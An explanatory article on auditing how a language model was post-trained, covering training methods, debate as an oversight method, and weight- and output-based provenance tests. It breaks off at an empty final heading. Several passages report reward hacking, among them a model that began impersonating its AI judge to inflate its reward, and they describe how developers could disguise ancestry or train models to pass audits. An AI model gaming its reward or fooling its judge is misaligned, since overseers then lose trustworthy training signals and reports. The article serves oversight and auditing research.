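# Inferring How a Language Model Was Post-Trained from Its Weights and Behavior

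## What post-training changes and what an auditor can examine

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training covers all later training that shapes how the model responds. It accounts for much of what users notice, such as whether the model follows instructions, which requests it refuses, and how it sets out its reasoning. Developers often publish little about this phase. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that open data and methods for post-training are frequently missing, and partly for that reason it publishes the whole recipe for its openly released models.

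An outsider can try to learn how a model was post-trained from the developer's account, the developer's records or the model itself. Often only the model is available, and the evidence in it is indirect because a finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, with no log of the steps that produced them. There are usually billions of weights. An auditor here is anyone outside the training team, such as a regulator, customer or researcher, who tests a claim about the training against evidence.

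### From text prediction to a base model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out formally:

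P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after a question about the capital of France, and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5. The response "Paris." has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This product becomes tiny for long responses, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. To write text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

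Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make the tokens that came next in the training documents more probable. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but has no particular tendency to help. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may write more questions, as if continuing a quiz page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as a mismatch between two objectives, predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

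The boundary between pretraining and post-training is blurry. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers released every stage, dataset and checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one point in training). After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the developers ran a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, to which they deliberately added instructions and worked reasoning. An auditor who uses a base model as the baseline for post-training may therefore find some of the later behavior already there.

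### The main post-training steps

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the post-training stage closest to pretraining. The data consists of prompts paired with example responses, written by people or by another model. Training raises the probability of each token in the example response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that popularized the usual sequence of post-training steps, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

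Writing good examples is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two responses is better. A reward model turns such comparisons into scores. Its data consists of prompts, each with two or more responses that a labeler has ranked; InstructGPT's covered 33,000 prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

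P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the labeler prefers A, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until the model assigns high probability to the labelers' actual choices, and leaves the language model unchanged at this stage.

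It changes in the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The data is now only prompts, 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no labels attached. The language model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model:

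r(response) − β × log [P_new(response) / P_start(response)]

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift toward odd responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. The datasets used to post-train InstructGPT were tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, yet labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

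Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure but replaces the human labeler with a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) first had a model criticize and rewrite its own harmful responses under written principles, and fine-tuned on the rewrites. They then showed a model pairs of responses and asked which one better satisfied a principle from a list of about ten. They trained a single preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) on these AI judgments of harmlessness and on human judgments of helpfulness, and that model supplied the reward. In other versions of RLAIF, the AI judge scores each response directly during training.

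Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It takes pairs consisting of a preferred and a rejected response, and minimizes

−log σ(β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

where Δ is the change in a response's log-probability relative to the starting model. The update makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues derived this from the same penalized objective that RLHF uses, which is why a model's own probabilities imply a reward.

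Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems with known solutions or tests and rewards the model when its answer passes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Its developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *WildTrace* (2026) outlines. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with those of the rest of the group. If two of eight answers are right, training makes those two more probable and the other six less probable. If all eight are right, the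 model learns nothing from the question because no answer did better than the others.

Few current models go through only one of these steps. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) traces a move from simple instruction tuning to multi-stage systems. The Olmo 3 reasoning models went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. For the 32-billion-parameter version, these stages took about 9 of the 56 days needed to produce the model. DeepSeek-R1 had two rounds of reinforcement learning with a large round of fine-tuning between them. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first round used only rule-based rewards, and the second added preference models for helpfulness and safety.

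### What an auditor might hold

How much of this history an auditor can hope to recover depends first on the material at hand.

| Artifact | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send prompts, count how often a behavior appears, compare wording and errors with those of other models |
| Token probabilities | Measure how probable the model finds any text the auditor supplies, including text it would almost never write |
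| Final weights | Read the internal activations, compute gradients, fine-tune the model, and repeat any test without the developer's knowledge |
| Base model and final weights | Subtract one set of weights from the other, and compare both models' probabilities and activations on identical text |
| A series of checkpoints | Place a change within a particular stage, or follow its growth within one |

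*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into similar grades. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or a few activations. White-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. The paper adds a separate category, outside-the-box access, for the developer's code, data, documentation and internal test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access more broadly, including the training procedure and source code, though typically not the training data. An auditor who reports a "white-box audit" may therefore not have seen how the training was set up.

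An auditor who sees only outputs may be testing a product that includes input and output filters, and cannot tell whether a behavior comes from the model's training or from those filters. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Still, outputs are the minimum that any auditor can reasonably ask for, and they come from the system that people use.

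An auditor can learn much more with access to the base model, but it is often unavailable. Qwen 3 32B, a widely used model with downloadable weights, has no released base version, so an auditor cannot compare the two to see what post-training changed. Olmo 3, by contrast, has public checkpoints from several stages of post-training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of one Olmo 3 model: one after SFT, one after DPO, 13 from within the RLVR stage and the final release. All were tested on the same 76 tasks with the same settings and scoring, so only the checkpoint varied. Outsiders could not run this experiment on a model released only in its final form.

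Checkpoints also help because some traces fade. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) relies on the fact that a model temporarily overfits to data it has recently seen, so it assigns those texts unusually high probability. A checkpoint saved soon after a batch of data should show this more clearly than the final weights. The paper's methods are part of a scheme called "Proof-of-Training-Data", in which the developer tries to convince a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. The scheme requires the developer to cooperate, at least by keeping and handing over material.

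### Four questions of rising difficulty

"How was this model trained?" is really several questions, and a method that answers one may have no bearing on the next.

1. Which earlier model does this one descend from?
2. What data did it see during post-training?
3. What objective did the training push it toward?
4. What procedure produced the judgments behind that objective?

Descent is the easiest to infer, because a developer who starts from an existing model copies its billions of weights and then changes them, usually by small amounts. Training data is harder to infer, because one example among many thousands changes the weights only slightly, and a model may assign a text high probability simply because the text is ordinary. To infer an objective, an auditor has to look at which responses became more probable and work out what score would have favored them, but several different scores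 might fit. For example, a preference for long answers could come from a reward for thoroughness or from labelers who skimmed the responses.

Training uses only the labels or scores that a judging procedure produces, not the procedure itself. A human ranking, an AI judge with written principles and an elaborate debate can all produce the same label or score. If two procedures gave identical verdicts on every response, training on either would produce the same model, apart from random variation between runs, and no examination of the weights could show which was used. An auditor can therefore find evidence of the procedure only where the procedures would have disagreed, and only if the training data included enough such cases to affect the model.

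In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks, with different AI judges supplying the reward. Two low-cost ways of choosing a judge cut estimated grading costs by about 99% and left the trained models, on average, only 1 to 3 points below those trained with the best judge tested. A developer could evidently replace an expensive judge with a cheaper one and lose little measured quality. But benchmark scores are coarse, and two models with equal scores may still differ in ways that a more specific test would catch.

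### A developer claims to have used debate

These difficulties all arise when a developer says it trained its model on the verdicts of debates between AI systems, but an ordinary preference model may have supplied the reward instead.

Debate is an oversight method, a procedure that produces the judgments a model learns from. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The hope is that the judge can recognize a flaw once it is pointed out, even if they could not have found it alone.

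Researchers long studied debate mainly as a way to help judges, and did little training of large models on the results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model through debate on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played two roles, a generator that wrote a solution and a critic that attacked it. A weaker model, frozen throughout, acted as the judge. It read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the remainder. In the comparison run, the same judge saw the solution with no critique. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, against 77.3% for a model rewarded by a checker that knew the answers. The runs differed more after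 the peak, when the model trained without a critic earned rising rewards while its accuracy fell, and began inserting remarks in which it impersonated the judge. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak.

So it can matter a good deal whether the debates took place. It may matter more in future, because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses theory about debate training as its central evidence that an AI system is safe to deploy, whereas earlier sketches relied on test results. If a preference model supplied the reward instead of the debates, that argument's premise is false, however well the model behaves in testing.

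An application of an oversight method is nominal when the developer claims the method, or formally runs it, but its judgments have little or no influence on the trained model. For example, a developer could hold thousands of debates and then give their verdicts a negligible weight in the reward. The verdicts may also depend little on the arguments. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic won on almost every prompt by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with a setup in which the judge heard only from the author of the answer. Debate made the judge's labels more accurate for three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. In those two, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong answers,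 and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. A developer using such a pair could truthfully report having run debates, even though the debates did not make the labels significantly more accurate than the simpler setup would have.

The auditor's task depends on the developer. A truthful developer trained the model as it claims, and its records will confirm this. A careless developer believes its claim, but a configuration error or an undocumented change caused training to use a different score. A concealing developer knows its claim is false and may prepare the model and the records to pass inspection.

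Carelessness has left at least two developers wrong about what their reward depended on, though neither case concerns debate. OpenAI has a policy against grading its models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because such grading could teach a model to hide its intentions. But it discovered that graders had scored this reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, affecting three Claude models, and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI found its error through an automated scan of past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT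 during RL"*. An auditor with only the finished models, and not the training logs, would have had to find the error from its effects.

Detecting concealment requires even stronger evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At level 1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At level 2, the auditor gathers direct evidence over months and can expose negligence, including gaps between stated and actual practice in the areas examined. Level 3 should catch most concealment. Only level 4, which uses tamper-evident logs and hardware that attests to what it ran, is meant to detect determined deception, including relatively small hidden training runs. In January 2026, they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Weights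 and outputs are only a small part of the evidence that the upper levels require.

### Weighing a test result

Evidence from a model will rarely be conclusive, so an auditor needs a way to judge its strength. A signature is a measurable property that is more likely under one training history than under another. One example is the impersonation of the judge, which, in the run without a critic, appeared in about 90% of outputs by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The debate-trained generator did not show the same hacking behaviors. Within that experiment, impersonation is a strong signature of training against an undefended judge. It might be useless elsewhere, because a developer who stopped training early or filtered out such remarks would leave no sign of it.

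Two rates determine how useful a test for a signature is: how often it flags models that have the history in question, and how often it flags models that don't, called the false positive rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. SWGDAM (2025), a US working group on forensic DNA analysis, directs laboratories to report the same ratio as a number, where a value above 1 favors the first of two competing propositions.

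Suppose a test for nominal debate training flags 80% of nominal cases and 5% of genuine ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If the auditor puts the chance of a nominal application at 10% before the test, the odds are 1 to 9. A flag raises them to 16 to 9, or a probability of 16/25 = 64%. Counting cases gives the same result. Among 1,000 developers who claim to use debate, 100 do so nominally, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 who are telling the truth, so 36% of the 125 flagged developers are flagged wrongly.

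The conclusion depends on the starting estimate as well as the test. If only 1% of such claims were nominal, the same flag would raise the probability to about 14%. In the original example, a clean result lowers the probability from 10% to about 2%.

In practice, the false positive rate is hard to measure because it requires running the test on models genuinely trained by debate, which are few and expensive to train. If a test flagged none of 20 such models, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the likelihood ratio falls below 6, and a flag raises the 10% estimate only to 39%. The 80% detection rate is also unreliable when a developer is hiding something, because it applies to nominal cases whose developers did nothing to avoid the test. A developer who knows what the test detects can train the model until it passes.

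## Identifying a model's ancestors and teachers

An auditor who wants to know what post-training changed must first know which model it started from. The usual measurement is the weight difference, which is the later model's weights minus the earlier model's. If the auditor picks the wrong base model, the subtraction still gives a result, but it mixes the effects of the training under study with other differences between the two models. For example, Llemma, a mathematics model, is a fine-tuned version of CodeLlama, which is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. An auditor who subtracted Llama 2's weights from Llemma's would attribute changes from the code training to the mathematics training.

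The auditor also needs to know that the model under audit is the one people use. A developer could submit one model for inspection and serve a compressed, updated or entirely different one.

An ancestor is a model whose weights the later model started training from. A teacher is a model whose outputs the later model trained on. Starting from another model's weights leaves different evidence than training on its text.

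### Testing two sets of weights for independence

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights. If two developers each draw their own, they end up with unrelated weights, even if they train on the same data. A developer who starts from someone else's finished model inherits its weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical test based on this difference. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption the test may reject, is that the two models began from independent random weights.

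It is hard to say how similar two models' weights must be to suggest that the models are related. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a symmetry. A language model is a stack of blocks, each containing a small network with thousands of hidden units. Each unit has its own incoming and outgoing weights, so swapping two units along with their weights doesn't change the function the model computes. The order of the units is therefore an accident of the random initialization. Independently trained models are not expected to have similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tuned model keeps its base model's order because fine-tuning adjusts the units' weights without reordering the units.

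The simplest version of the test has four steps:

1. Measure the similarity between model A and model B, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random. This makes a copy of A that was just as likely to come out of training as A itself.
3. Measure the copy's similarity to B, and repeat with new shuffles, say 99 times.
4. Count how many copies are at least as similar to B as the original A.

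If the models are independent, the original is one of 100 equally likely versions of A, so it has exactly a 1% chance of being the closest to B. If no copy is closer, the p-value is 1%. Smaller p-values would take many more shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. They find the best one-to-one matching between A's units and B's units and use a correlation to test whether units tend to match those in the same position. The correlation has a known distribution when the models are independent, so a formula can replace the shuffling. They then combine the p-values from all the blocks.

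The p-value is exact only if the initialization and training algorithm treat all of A's hidden units alike, as standard initialization and the common training algorithms do. An algorithm that gave unit 1 a higher learning rate than unit 2 would break this assumption. The test assumes nothing about B or either model's data, so in a dispute, A's developer can rely on a low p-value without trusting anything B's developer says.

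Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, some too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. The test still linked Llemma to Llama 2 after training on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's own pretraining budget. To check for false alarms, they trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset with different starting weights and data order. At four points in training, the p-values were scattered as chance would predict. Comparing outputs worked much less well. Llama 2's next-token probabilities were closer to those of Amber, a model with no shared ancestry, than to those of its descendant CodeLlama.

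A developer can hide a copy from this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which removes the similarity by position without changing how the model works. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture. Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust version for these cases. In most current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies their results together. Any shuffle has to move both sets together or the model breaks. The robust test matches the units of A and B once by their gate values and once by their up values, then checks whether the two matchings agree. If the models are related, the matchings agree even after a shuffle.

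The robust test has no proven false positive rate. But across 141 independent pairs, its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and they were close to 0 for every related pair. To see whether ancestry could be disguised, the researchers retrained the hidden-unit networks of Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, from scratch, one block at a time. The test still linked the retrained parts to Llama 2. The researchers could not try every possible disguise, because nobody has a full list of the changes that leave a model's outputs intact.

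Because the robust test works block by block, it can also show how a developer used an ancestor. Meta has disclosed that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning (removing parts of) Llama 3.1 8B. The test identified which blocks of the larger model each block of the smaller one probably came from. In the first block, the 8,192 surviving hidden units seemed to come from all over the original 14,336.

### Fingerprints

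An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular ancestor may want to compare a model with a whole catalogue of others. Fingerprints suit this task because they reduce each model to a compact description. HuRef builds its fingerprint from a model's weights. According to *ImF* (2025), it treats the weights as one long vector and relies on that vector's direction staying stable after pretraining. Someone could rearrange the weights to disguise a model, so HuRef compares products of certain weight matrices, which simple rearrangements leave unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found other rearrangements that evade it.

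*REEF* (2024) compares what the models compute. The auditor gives both models the same 200 questions and records their activations partway through the network. For each model, the method builds a 200-by-200 table of how similarly the model represents each pair of questions. It then scores the match between the two tables, K and L, after centering them:

CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

The numerator multiplies corresponding entries and adds the products, and the denominator removes differences in overall size. A score of 1 means the tables are proportional. Shuffling hidden units doesn't affect the score, because the tables compare questions rather than units.

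Published results for these methods vary widely. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), HuRef and REEF each identified the right base model for all 48 derived models tested. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran REEF on a pool of 34 models. REEF ranked the right answer first in only 15 of 22 cases, though it ranked it in the top three in 21. In a 14-model test, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlapped.

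Part of the explanation may be that the tasks differ. The 48 derived models came from six families, so a method only had to score the true base above a few alternatives. An accusation about a single pair needs a threshold that unrelated models rarely cross, and unrelated models can come to represent the same questions in similar ways. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report results of this second kind on a benchmark called LeaFBench:

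| Method | What it compares | Related pairs detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | Activations on the same questions | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 94.3% |
| PDF | Spread of the attention weights in each layer | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Token embeddings, then other weight matrices | 100% |

MDIR is Zhang and Goldstein's own method. It starts from the embeddings, the list of numbers that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. It computes the rotation that best aligns one model's embeddings with the other's, and then finds the simple reordering of dimensions closest to that rotation. For a descendant that nobody has disguised, the best reordering should be no reordering at all. The p-value is approximately

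p ≈ d! × exp(−t² / 2)

where d is the number of embedding dimensions and t is the overlap between the rotation and the reordering, which can be at most d. The exponential is roughly the chance that a random rotation overlaps that much with one particular reordering. The factor d! corrects for having searched through all of them. With 4,096 dimensions, the result becomes significant once t passes about 245, or 0.06 per dimension on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A model can thus drift a long way from its ancestor and still give a tiny p-value. MDIR doesn't need to run either model, but Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of disguises might escape it.

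### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

The method labeled PDF became known through a public accusation. On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many parallel sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B by upcycling, which means expanding an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

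Their evidence came from the attention weights, which control how a model draws on earlier tokens. Each layer has four attention matrices. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each matrix's entries, which gave one curve across the layers for each type of matrix. They then rescaled the curves and correlated them between models. Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found close matches between models whose shared ancestry was public, including Qwen1.5-MoE and the smaller Qwen model from which its developers had upcycled it. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accusation also cited a leftover Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

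Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab describing the model as "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The accusation later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder, though an archived copy survived.

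The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it might seem. The method reduces billions of weights to four numbers per layer, which measure how widely the weights are spread but not their individual values. Similar architectures and training settings might produce similar curves without any copying. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attributed to shared infrastructure and methods. Neighboring layers also tend to have similar values, so a standard significance test, which treats each layer as an independent observation, would overstate the significance of the correlation. The paper reports no false positive rate.

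The later LeaFBench result supports the accusers' method. A detection rate of 99.2% with 1% false positives gives a likelihood ratio of about 99, which would raise an auditor's estimate of the chance of copying from 1% to 50%, or from 10% to about 92%. These updates assume that Pangu's score would cross the benchmark's threshold, and that the unrelated pairs in the benchmark are as similar as two independently trained models of this kind would be.

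The copyright notice is evidence about code, and developers often reuse published code while training their own weights. Huawei's reply is consistent with that. The notice still slightly supports the accusation, because copying weights would usually involve reusing the matching code too. On this evidence, copying is a reasonable suspicion but not an established fact. Both models have public weights, so anyone could investigate further with a test that compares individual hidden units across architectures, such as the robust test of Zhu and colleagues. Similar training settings would not explain a strong match on that test.

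### From related pairs to a family tree

Independence tests can sort a collection of models into families. The 21 models that Zhu and colleagues examined fall into six. But the tests do not show who descended from whom. If B and C are both fine-tuned versions of A, then B and C also test as related, and the result looks just like that of a parent and child. An auditor who took B for the base of C would measure

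C − B = (C − A) − (B − A)

and so would mistake the absence of B's training for an effect of C's. Release dates can rule out some arrangements, and so can the developers' documentation if the auditor trusts it.

The order in which a model saw its training data can help show which of two related models descends from the other, because that order is specific to one training run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on this idea that doesn't require the suspect model's weights.

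### Testing for descent without the weights

A simpler approach is to check whether two models give the same answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models short random prompts that have no obvious continuation and count how often the models produce the same next token. They also measure how often the suspected descendant agrees with control models known not to be its ancestors. They infer descent only if it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control.

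This method requires only access to outputs. On two benchmarks covering more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, 3,000 prompts per model were enough to find 80–90% of derived models, and 90–95% of the reported relationships were correct. That second percentage would be lower if most of the pairs an auditor tested were unrelated. The researchers cut the number of prompts to about 500, with similar accuracy, by choosing those on which the candidate parents disagreed most.

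The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which contained more specialized models. Using more prompts can also reduce precision, because the test begins to detect real similarities unrelated to descent. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared two 1.4-billion-parameter models from Pythia, a family of research models. The two were trained separately, one on a text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. They agreed on 79.8% of tokens, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned descendant on only 77.1%. The test would have declared the two independent models related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. That p-value shows only that the pair agree more than the controls do, which can happen because of similar training data even if neither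 model descends from the other.

The training-order test avoids this problem. It uses the higher probability that models give to recently seen data, a pattern that partly survives later training. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the order of the examples is random. A model with no connection to the training run has no way of reflecting that order, however similar its own data. The test takes examples from the suspected ancestor's training data and computes a rank correlation:

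correlation between [log P_suspect(example) − log P_reference(example)] and the example's position in training

The reference is an unrelated model, and subtracting its log-probability removes the effect of some texts being easier to predict. If the suspect descends from the training run, it should assign slightly higher probability to examples that appeared later in the run. The correlation between training order and the log-probability difference is typically 0.001 to 0.1, but with enough examples, a correlation this small is still very unlikely to arise by chance. The p-value is exact as long as the developer shuffled the data.

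Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models, and all but six had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. Post-training hardly weakened the trace. For OLMo 2 7B, the p-value was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the base model and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the final model after SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The three clearest failures were small models whose fine-tuning had also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of a widely used 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The documentation lists the training data without duplicates, but the model's probabilities follow the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

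The auditor needs the ancestor's training data in the order it was used, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. The auditor also needs the suspect model's token probabilities, or must estimate them by sampling. For OLMo 7B, sampling just one token after each of 3 million text fragments still gave a p-value of 0.00016. The researchers estimated that a typical test of a commercial model would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices. In principle, the method could also tie a model to a particular post-training run if that run's data was shuffled, but their experiments used only pretraining data.

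None of this evidence shows how well output tests would work against a developer who expects them. Nikolić and colleagues considered only developers who did not try to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026), which presents a newer output-based test, also assumes that the provider does not adapt the model or filter the auditor's queries.

### Checking which model an interface serves

An auditor who has examined a set of weights may still need to confirm that the provider is serving those weights to customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The auditor generates text from the reference weights, collects text from the provider's interface using the same prompts and settings, and tests the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same probability distribution.

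Their test counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same character or token. It then computes

distance = (average match within the reference sample) + (average match within the interface sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples)

Suppose two reference responses match at 20 positions on average, and so do two interface responses, but a reference response and an interface response match at only 12. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 16. It would be close to 0 if both samples came from the same model. The auditor repeatedly draws pairs of samples from the reference model and measures the distance between them to find out how large a distance chance alone could produce.

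With 25 prompts and about 10 responses to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as compression and watermarking, at a 5% false positive rate. It was much weaker at detecting mild compression, in which the provider stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. The test caught every swap to a different model, except within the Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters. It also detected light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even after a single pass through the data.

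In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some differences were as large as those between Llama and a different model, but the test can't identify whether the cause is compression, a watermark, a software error or a different model. An auditor who finds a mismatch knows only that conclusions drawn from the weights may not hold for the product.

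Even a match covers only the prompts and period that the auditor tested. A provider that recognized the auditor's account could use the approved model only for that account, so the auditor should collect responses through ordinary customer accounts. For models with no public weights, the auditor needs another reference, such as earlier responses from the same interface. Those can show whether the model has changed since, but not whether it was the right model to begin with. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only one response per prompt from the interface. It checks where the served tokens rank among the reference model's probabilities, so the auditor must be able to run the reference model and read those probabilities.

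### Looking for a teacher

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The student can start from random weights or an unrelated base model, so it need not inherit any of the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore count a student and its teacher as independent. A developer could train a model largely on the outputs of a rival's model, and a test comparing the two models' weights could still find them independent.

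The student's outputs may still resemble the teacher's. Gao and colleagues could tell most of their 13 models apart from about 250 responses each. But a student is not an exact copy of its teacher, so a test for equality would reject the true teacher along with every other candidate. The auditor would have to look for the closest candidate, which may simply have similar training data, as with the two Pythia models. Zhang and Goldstein also cite evidence that models of different origin give nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. To measure how much of the resemblance comes from this teacher in particular, the auditor would need control students trained in the same way on text from other teachers.

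The training-order test could in principle detect a teacher. A student that learned from the teacher's text is not independent of the teacher's training run, so a low p-value would be evidence of a connection. It would not distinguish a student that inherited the teacher's weights from one that trained on its text. The derived models in Kuditipudi and colleagues' main experiments had all inherited weights, so those experiments do not measure how much of the training-order signal would survive distillation.

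An auditor who can obtain the student's post-training data has a more direct option, which is to test whether the suspected teacher wrote it. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed two methods for text of unknown origin:

- **Matching phrases.** The auditor counts how often short token sequences from the text appear in each part of the teacher's training data, and checks whether later parts match more often. This needs a lot of text. For a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 1.28 million tokens gave a median p-value of 0.025.
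- **Retraining.** The auditor repeats the last part of the teacher's training with the data in a different order, and checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. For OLMo 2 7B, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, though results varied widely between trials.

Both methods require the teacher's own training data, so the teacher's developer would usually have to run them or help. The methods may also fail if the student's developer rewrote or heavily filtered the text before using it.

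If the student and teacher started from the same base model, a weight test will show that they are related whether or not one taught the other. The auditor then has to rely on the text, or on records of where the training data came from. Whether the student was distilled from the teacher can affect every later inference about the student, since distillation can pass on signs of an oversight method used only on the teacher.

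## What the differences between checkpoints reveal

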